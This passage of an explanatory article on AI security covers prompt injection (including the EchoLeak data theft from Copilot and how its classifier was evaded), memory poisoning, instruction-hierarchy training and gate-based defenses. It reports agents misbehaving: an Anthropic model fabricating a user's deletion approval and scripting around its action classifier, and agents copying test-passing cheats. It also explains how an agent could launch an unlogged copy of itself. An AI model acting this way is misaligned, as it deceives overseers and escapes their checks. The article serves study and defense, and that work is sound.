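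The model's answers must also be deterministic. The researchers always took the highest-scoring token and fixed every random setting, so a rule that worked once would work every time. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right would have about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Even without errors, the method is extremely slow. On a string of n symbols, moving the universal machine one place to the left takes 2n steps. Moving it to the right is much harder, because each rule rewrites a symbol according to its right-hand neighbor, so information travels only to the left. To get one place to the right, a mark has to go almost all the way around the string. The system keeps track of this with a fast mark and a slow one, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the second and minute hands of a clock running backward. The move takes

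n(n − 1)² + 3n steps

With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400. At one model call per second, the move to the right would take more than eleven days.

Schuurmans and colleagues prove that with the same form of text generation, even a 4-gram model can run any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is just a table that gives the next symbol for each combination of three earlier ones. The loop, the growing string and a suitable table are therefore enough, without a neural network. But someone has to build the rules into a 4-gram model, while Gemini and Llama could take them from a prompt. This difference matters for read-only protection because users can change a prompt.

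### Networks that nobody had trained

The 2024 paper ended by conjecturing that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. It called this conjecture "admittedly extreme".

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with small networks whose random weights stayed frozen. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so the researchers trained an encoder network to turn each symbol of the Lag system into a list of numbers, and a decoder network to turn the frozen network's output back into symbols. Training lasted up to 20,000 rounds, each using all 1,857 rules. The researchers tried three network designs, each with 30 sets of random weights. When the lists were 64 numbers long, every run ended with all the rules correct. Each design had a minimum size below which the method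 failed.

How much the frozen network contributes is debatable. The encoder translates one symbol at a time, but the right answer depends on two, so the frozen network must at least combine them. However, the rules entered the system only through the training of the encoder and decoder. The codes for about 250 symbols contain 16,000 numbers, which is more than enough room for the answers to all 1,857 rules, since those take only about 15,000 bits. The three designs also combine their inputs in very different ways, which suggests that many fixed ways of mixing two inputs would work. The result is better evidence that a random network is flexible enough for a trained encoder to use than that the network can already compute by itself.

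In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the weights of transformers' middle layers at random values and trained only the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. Large networks trained this way scored 100% on four simple tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses match.

The random networks did much worse when they had to store information. On a test of memorizing arbitrary facts, a random network learned under 5% of them, while a fully trained network of the same size learned 81%. The random network stored 0.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.9 for the fully trained one. At writing children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trainable weights did only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical, but the stories made little sense.

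*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions if it is given the right "soft prompt". A soft prompt consists of lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. Hsu and Lai calculated these numbers by solving equations, without any training. The prompt encodes the function's values at sample points. For a new point, the network averages those values, giving the most weight to the nearest samples. So the prompt contains the function, and the frozen network only compares and averages. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt.

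### Universal but not reliable

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training gives a model "programmability", meaning that prompts producing a desired behavior become easier to find. They also argue that a language model's failures at logic or planning can't be due to an inherent limit on what it can compute, since some prompt would have produced the right result.

This is true in principle for any computable task, given the loop and the growing string. But finding that prompt may be as hard as solving the problem, and running it may take longer than anyone can wait. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. A universal machine could prove a theorem without having learned any mathematics, by trying all possible proofs until it found a correct one, but learning would let it find the proof faster.

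A language model capable of universal computation can still be bad at following rules exactly. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 tag systems, which are close relatives of Lag systems. Each tag system in the test deleted two symbols per step. The models had to run up to 30 steps and write down the whole string after each one. Llama 4 Maverick completed 19 of the 100 without a mistake, and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 10.

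The universality proofs used these same two models. In the proofs, a loop kept track of the string, and the model only had to look up one pair of symbols in a fresh prompt that the researchers had tuned for the purpose. When the models had to keep track of the string themselves, they usually made a mistake within 30 steps.

Newer models are better at this. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94 of the 100. Wu and colleagues then let it continue on ten systems for up to 1,000 steps, and it failed on all of them, between step 16 and step 683. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model working through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat each basic operation and compared the answers.

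Language models still have trouble with longer and harder tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested frontier models on tracking a changing state through a long input. They did well on the simpler types of problem, but on the harder types they did no better than chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### What is left to the prompt

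Fixing a language model's code and weights doesn't rule out any computation in principle, as long as someone can choose the text, run the model in a loop and add storage. An owner can rule some computations out by capping the length of the text and the number of steps, but the capped model could still do nearly everything people normally use it for, including harmful things.

Frozen weights keep the model's response to any given text the same, apart from random choices. They also fix the knowledge and skill the model brings to a task, so anything more has to come from the text or from outside tools. In theory, the text could contain a better model, written as data for the Lag system, but this is impractical. Even the 8-gigabyte version of Llama 3 8B would make a string of at least 64 billion binary symbols, and a single move to the right on that string would take more than 10³² model calls.

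There are much faster ways to get new behavior from a frozen model. If the model can write and run scripts, an ordinary computer can do the exact calculations at full speed. Plain instructions can also call up skills the weights already hold from training, so a user can switch the same model from translating a letter to writing a program with one sentence. In practice, what a frozen model does depends heavily on which skills its weights contain and on who writes the text it reads. The researchers in these experiments wrote all of that text, but an assistant that opens emails and web pages also reads text written by strangers.

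## Assistants that follow instructions found in documents

An assistant asked to summarize a user's inbox reads every message in it, including messages from strangers. If a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward last month's mail to some address, the assistant may follow it. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that appear in a document or message but did not come from its user. The attacker does not need a bug in the inference code or access to the weights, and changes only the input x in the formula F(W, m, x).

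### One sequence of tokens

Before each reply, the software around a model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the assistant has opened into a single text. Special markers usually show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the network processes them with the same weights as everything else. The model is trained to treat text differently according to the markers around it, but no step in the inference code enforces the difference. A processor can block execution of a page of memory because executing an instruction and reading a number are different operations, whereas a language model only scores possible next tokens, and any token in the text can affect the scores.

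Telephone companies once had a similar problem, as the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). In the 1960s, people could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into it. John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop such tricks entirely, because commands to the telephone switch traveled on the same line as voices. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, so playing tones into the phone no longer worked.

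Schneier saw no comparable fix for language models yet, because people want a model's input to change what it does. For example, a user might ask an assistant to work through the to-do list in a file, and the assistant should then follow the instructions in that file. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on both what the user asked for and where the sentence came from.

Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against this comparison in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that the comparison makes the problem look more fixable than it is. Websites can stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, in which the site sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's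 text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text only as a value, such as a name to look up, even if it contains a command. This works because a database handles commands and values differently. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, limit the damage, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more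 rights than that person. For example, while it reads a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

A model may be able to learn a good boundary between instructions and information even though none is built in. People receive both through the same eyes and ears, yet a human assistant would rarely forward confidential files because a stranger asked them to in a letter. When a reader made a similar comparison, Schneier replied that people have millennia of experience with the mistakes human assistants make, while AI assistants are new and still changing. Experiments are needed to find out how well models can learn the boundary.

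### An email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds relevant ones to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this attack the first known case of prompt injection that could extract data from an AI system in commercial use.

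The attack began when the employee asked Copilot about something confidential and its search also retrieved the attacker's email. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put sensitive details from its input into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as it would for an image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Any email or file that the employee could open was potentially exposed.

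Microsoft had three defenses against attacks like this. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which websites could supply images. The researchers got past the classifier by wording the email like an ordinary business message to a person, and they found gaps in the other two defenses. Displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send data out, even though Copilot could not send emails itself.

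Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Aim published its findings in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft removed embedded images and certain links from outside content, among other changes. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Apple had responded to the iPhone attack in much the same way.

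### Success rates in 2026

Developers now test their models against prompt injection and publish the results. The most detailed recent figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The results vary enormously with the task and the attacker:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
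|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
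| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

The extra safeguards are probes that inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

The security company Gray Swan had trained the automated coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this easier for the attacker than real conditions, since outsiders usually don't know the exact setup and may be detected if they keep trying. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. The weaker coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The stronger one succeeded at least once in 36 of them, even with the probes switched on.

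The high attack success rates in coding came from an older model. When a separate classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity danger, it passes the request from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test without probes, and every successful attack was on one of them. The older model therefore followed the injected instruction roughly nine times out of ten, while Fable 5.1 never followed it in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. These rates aren't fully comparable, because the classifier determined which requests each model received. Still, the classifier, a safeguard against misuse, had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection.

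On the mixed tasks, the best competing model in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests too. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

OpenAI reports a large gap between direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in material an agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 3.77% for indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The two sets of rates are not comparable because the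 tests used different attacks and tasks.

Models have improved. By early August 2026, Schneier's blog had published a post titled *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. But OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers, such as its own ChatGPT Atlas, would probably persist (Nolan 2025, in *Fortune*).

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Much of this improvement comes from training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes teaching models to prioritize the most trusted source when instructions conflict. The sources include safety policies in system messages, the developer's guidance, the user's requests and text found online. After OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on examples of such conflicts, its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

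OpenAI also generates attacks automatically. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while they train to resist it. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls something an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It earns a reward if its injection works, and the defending models earn one if they resist it and complete the original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

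In one test, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also practiced on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

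GPT-Red, the attacker used in this training, took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals. However, the 0.05% failure rate for chat attacks measures resistance to the same attacker the model trained against, and OpenAI says that further training of attackers has turned up new threats. The boundary the model learns is stored in its weights, so it remains a tendency that a new attack might overcome.

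### Marking data inside the network

Another approach gives the network a clearer signal about which text is data. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Normally, the word "delete" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, and the model has to distinguish the two from the surrounding text. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the inference code so that a token gets a different embedding when it comes from data.

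The method takes the numbers in a data token's embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). If a token's embedding contains (3, 1) in an instruction, it contains (−1, 3) in a document. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights. It also preserves the distances between data tokens, so the model can reuse much of what it has already learned. The surrounding software labels the data tokens, so a document can't change its own label by imitating a marker.

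The researchers applied ASIDE to six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, then trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained unmodified versions that had only markers and a written explanation to show which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data and checked whether the model carried it out. A good model should do so only when it appears in the instruction. ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, usually with little effect on performance on ordinary tasks.

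Attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell only from 45% to 36%. Results also varied between models. In one test, the rate dropped from 47% to 8% for Qwen 3 8B but barely changed for Llama 2 7B.

Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the numbers inside one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer on. When they gave an injected instruction the embeddings of a real one, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the label affected its behavior. But some injections worked even with correct labels. The label influences the network without reliably preventing it from following instructions in data, whereas a processor always stops when a program tries to execute a page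 marked as data.

ASIDE requires control of the inference code and further training of the weights, so a company that only rents access to a model cannot add it. The ASIDE paper tests only single exchanges in which each text's role is known in advance. In a longer conversation, the same document may be data at one point and a list of tasks to carry out at another.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, leaves the model vulnerable to instructions in documents but controls what happens around it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, CaMeL uses two language models. One, the planner, sees the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other, the reader, extracts information from documents but has no access to tools. A fixed interpreter carries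 out the plan.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting notes to the address that Bob gave in his last email. The plan might look like this:

```
email = latest message from Bob
address = reader(email, "What address does Bob give?")
send(notes, to = address)
```

Any instructions planted in the email reach only the reader. They can't add a step to the plan, such as deleting the inbox, because the planner never receives them. In this respect the plan works like control-flow integrity.

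But hostile text could still make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the planned steps would then send the notes to the attacker. This is much like a data-only attack on a server. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the action. For instance, it could refuse to send the notes because the attacker is not allowed to read them.

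In tests, CaMeL blocks almost all attacks but also prevents much legitimate work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares it with a competing system, also called Agent-Sentry, on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% for utility, a measure of how much legitimate work still gets done, and took 26.6 seconds per run on average. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks, scored 95.1% for utility and took 4.3 seconds. These figures come from the competing system's developers, who had an interest in the result, but a low utility score for CaMeL is plausible because it writes its plan before reading the documents, which works poorly when the documents determine the next step.

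By the same figures, Agent-Sentry let through about eight times as many attacks (5.7% against 0.7%). It also has another language model judge about 3% of proposed actions, and an attacker might be able to mislead that model too. *PACE* (2026) lists many other systems that restrict an agent from outside, including FIDES, which labels data by its source, and IPIGuard, which restricts how an agent's tools can depend on one another.

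### A gate that every action must pass

Security engineers call the ideal version of such a gate a reference monitor. It must check every action, be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify completely.

Read-only code can limit an AI system when it controls what the system can send out. Suppose a read-only gate lets an assistant send messages only to addresses inside the company, and the assistant has no other way to communicate. Then no email can make it send a message to an outsider, however the email is worded. This holds even if an attacker finds an input that makes the frozen model carry out an elaborate computation, because the result still has to pass the gate. To verify the limit, people need to check that the gate works and that the assistant has no way around it, but they don't need to understand the model's billions of weights.

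*AgentCap* (2026) comes close to this design. A gateway outside the model checks every tool call based on what the user asked for, where the information came from and how much the agent may spend. Permissions apply only to the current request. No attack in two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.4. Attackers who can study the gateway and adapt to it may do better, and Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. AgentCap does not yet track the origin of information that an agent saves and reads again in a later session.

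The Copilot attack shows how easily a designer can overlook a way for data to leave a system. Displaying an image had the same effect as sending a message, though it did not look like sending one. A gate for Copilot would have had to cover the software that displayed its answers as well as the tools it could use.

The gate's policy and any evidence the gate relies on also need protection. If an agent can edit the list of permitted addresses, freezing the program that reads the list achieves little. Anthropic found a related problem while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. A check required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. Nobody had attacked the system, and the check may have worked as designed. It needed to get the approval directly from the user, through a channel the model could not write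 to.

In another case, while the classifier that approves its actions was unavailable, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to work around future outages. The script would run any command added to a text file. A gate that approved the script once, without checking the commands it later ran, would have given the agent a way to run any command. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in such ways in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

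Even a perfect gate enforces only its policy, so it can let through a valid but wrong output, as the gate around the collision-avoidance network would. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model returns a high score. The score is a valid number, based on the right document and sent to the right person. To catch the error, the gate would have to judge the candidate's qualifications, which is the job the recruiter gave the model.

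## Agents that change through stored notes, skills and each other's output

A prompt injection usually stops working when the session ends, because the hostile text is no longer in the model's context. The injection can last much longer if the agent saves something to its persistent memory, the m in the formula F(W, m, x). An agent with read-only code and frozen weights can still gain abilities and habits through that memory.

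The simplest memory is a notes file, which the software adds to the model's input at the start of every session. A coding agent might note that a project's full test suite takes an hour to run and that a faster one exists. The next session starts with that knowledge, although the model hasn't changed.

An agent with too many notes to load at once needs a way to search them. The software turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the new task, and loads the notes whose numbers are most similar to the task's. Some agents also save programs they have written so they can run them again. When a session grows too long for the model to read, the software can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Details missing from the summary no longer affect what the agent does.

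### A library of programs in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that played the video game Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers could only send GPT-4 text and read its replies, so they could not change its weights. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a short program to do it. The software ran the program and sent any error messages back to GPT-4, which revised it. Once a second copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the software saved the program with a description. For each new task, the software retrieved the five most relevant saved programs, and new programs could build on old ones.

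To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mostly made Voyager faster, reducing the average number of prompting rounds from 26 to 36 down to 18 to 21, depending on the task. AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, benefited more. It failed all 12 attempts by itself but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. These samples are small, but they show that one agent can pass abilities to another as files.

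### Gains from memory alone

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) had agents save lessons in words instead of programs. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without outside feedback on which answers were correct, and wrote short notes on what had worked or what to avoid. Before the next task, the software searched for relevant notes and added them to the agent's instructions.

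The researchers tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real problems in software projects:

| Model | Test | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
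| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

On WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. On the software problems, memory closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two models, so the weights mattered much more there.

The notes helped even though the judge was unreliable. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the notes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%. Notes on successes alone raised it to only 46.5%, so the notes on failures also helped.

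*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and kept a long "playbook" of separate tips. The same model did the tasks, drew lessons from the results and wrote the new tips, without help from a stronger model. A fixed program merged the tips into the playbook. The agent's average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when it learned only during the test, and to 59.5% when it had also practiced beforehand.

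Storing separate tips avoids a problem with summaries. In an earlier system, the model rewrote its whole memory after every task. One rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory.

Memory can also make an agent worse if the agent gets poor feedback. In AppWorld, an agent can see whether its code runs. Zhang and colleagues had an agent label terms in financial documents without any such signal, and learning during the test lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

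In these systems, the procedure for turning experience into notes is mostly fixed. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise the written skills it uses to build its context, so the way an agent learns can also be stored as data and changed.

### Side effects of ordinary notes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects of learning when no attacker is involved. A coding agent using Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarized its strategies in notes. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison doesn't show whether particular lessons weakened the refusals or any long block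 of programming advice would have had the same effect.

They also wrote 40 misleading records of past work for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one example, the record showed customers giving high ratings after refunds, so the agent began to offer refunds nobody had requested. In another, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading record in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the records, this figure measures how readily models follow a bad record, not how often such records build up in normal use.

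### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's persistent memory. David Kasabji, a security specialist quoted in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), points out that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings, and saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is canceled and the assistant recommends that company. Someone who checked only the web pages and messages from that later session would find nothing hostile.

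In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an attack works when the attacker has only one interaction with the agent and can't read or edit its memory. The attacker wanted the agent to give a chosen answer whenever a later user asked about a chosen topic. The researchers filled the agent's memory with conversations on 19 topics, planted one hostile record, and then asked roughly 50 questions on the target topic. They repeated this ten times.

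The attack succeeds only if the memory search retrieves the planted record and the record then steers the model's answer. On MemoryOS, one of the two memory systems tested, the search retrieved the record for 46.5% of questions, and the record steered the answer in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On the other system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%.

The agent mostly answered questions on other subjects normally, so its users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Tian and colleagues also describe planting the record through a compromised tool. Repairing the tool does not stop the attack, because the record is already in memory. But the attacker needed access to the weights of the agent's model. The tests used small open models, and an attack built for one family of models usually failed on another.

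A much simpler attack also works. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to an assistant's memory of long conversations, such as a remark that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. Three false statements for each of 120 questions made up about 1.2% of the memory and reduced the assistant's accuracy on those questions from 85% to 30%. A filter that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test let through all 360 false statements, because they contained no instructions and could not be identified as false without the right answers. The attacker had to know roughly what the user would ask.

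Companies have already tried to plant memories in assistants that people use. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts, from 31 companies, to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. Many websites hid the instruction behind a button that offered to summarize the page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools made the buttons easy to add.

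The report counts attempts and does not estimate how many assistants changed their recommendations. Microsoft says that the attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that several previously reported techniques no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that work in teams read each other's output, so one agent's behavior can affect another's without any change to either agent's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.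 Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway.

Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a record of their teammates' latest code, which labeled programs that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without seeing an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

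Vaid considers two explanations for the spread. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may copy a method because it works. The experiments support both. When the record showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

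Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

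The paper concludes that cheating generalizes to new tasks, but this depended on what remained in the agent's context. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance with 168 agents in each group. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

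So in these experiments the habit carried over mainly through the current text, x, and barely, if at all, through saved notes, m. Other notes may behave differently, since those in Shao and colleagues' experiment had a large effect on refusals. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a single faulty test.

### Writing a new program instead of editing the old one

An agent that can write and run programs may not need to edit its own code, since it can write a separate program instead. Voyager, for example, gained new abilities from the programs it saved, without access to GPT-4's code. If an agent can also send requests to a language model, it can create a new agent without changing its own code, by writing a short loop that runs the same model with different instructions and without the original software's logging.

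*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) argues more generally that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in versatile enough ways can in principle modify itself. An agent could change even a program in a read-only chip if it controlled a robot that could replace the chip, as Appel did by hand with the voting machine.

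Even if an agent can write its own programs, its owner can limit what those programs have access to. Browsers already do this with the scripts in web pages. A script can have almost any complexity, but it normally can't rewrite the browser or start another one, because the browser doesn't give it that access. An owner can similarly run an agent's programs on an isolated machine with no network connection, no copy of the weights and no way to call a model. The agent can still write programs to sort data or solve equations there, but it can't use them to start a copy of itself elsewhere. Training a better model would also take data and a great deal of computing power, and the owner can withhold both.

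The argument therefore shows that read-only code does not stop an agent from gaining new abilities. An owner may still be able to limit what the agent's programs can reach, but such limits make the agent less useful. Without network access, for example, it can't do many of the jobs people want agents for.

Saved programs need checking even when nobody intends harm. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents based on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases. When the agents looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A flaw in a tool saved to an agent's library can carry over into every later task that uses the tool.

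### Protecting a memory without making it useless

The obvious defense against false notes is to record where each one came from and prefer trusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company. When Aegis searches its memory, it ranks notes mainly by

score = s × similarity + t × trust

Similarity measures how closely a note matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. The weights on similarity and trust are s and t, so, other things being equal, an outside note outranks one from the user's conversations if its similarity is higher by at least 0.7t/s.

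With the product's original settings, s = 0.60 and t = 0.15, that threshold was 0.175. The planted notes repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the true ones. The defense had almost no effect, and accuracy was 32%. Karunanidhi then changed the settings to s = 0.45 and t = 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

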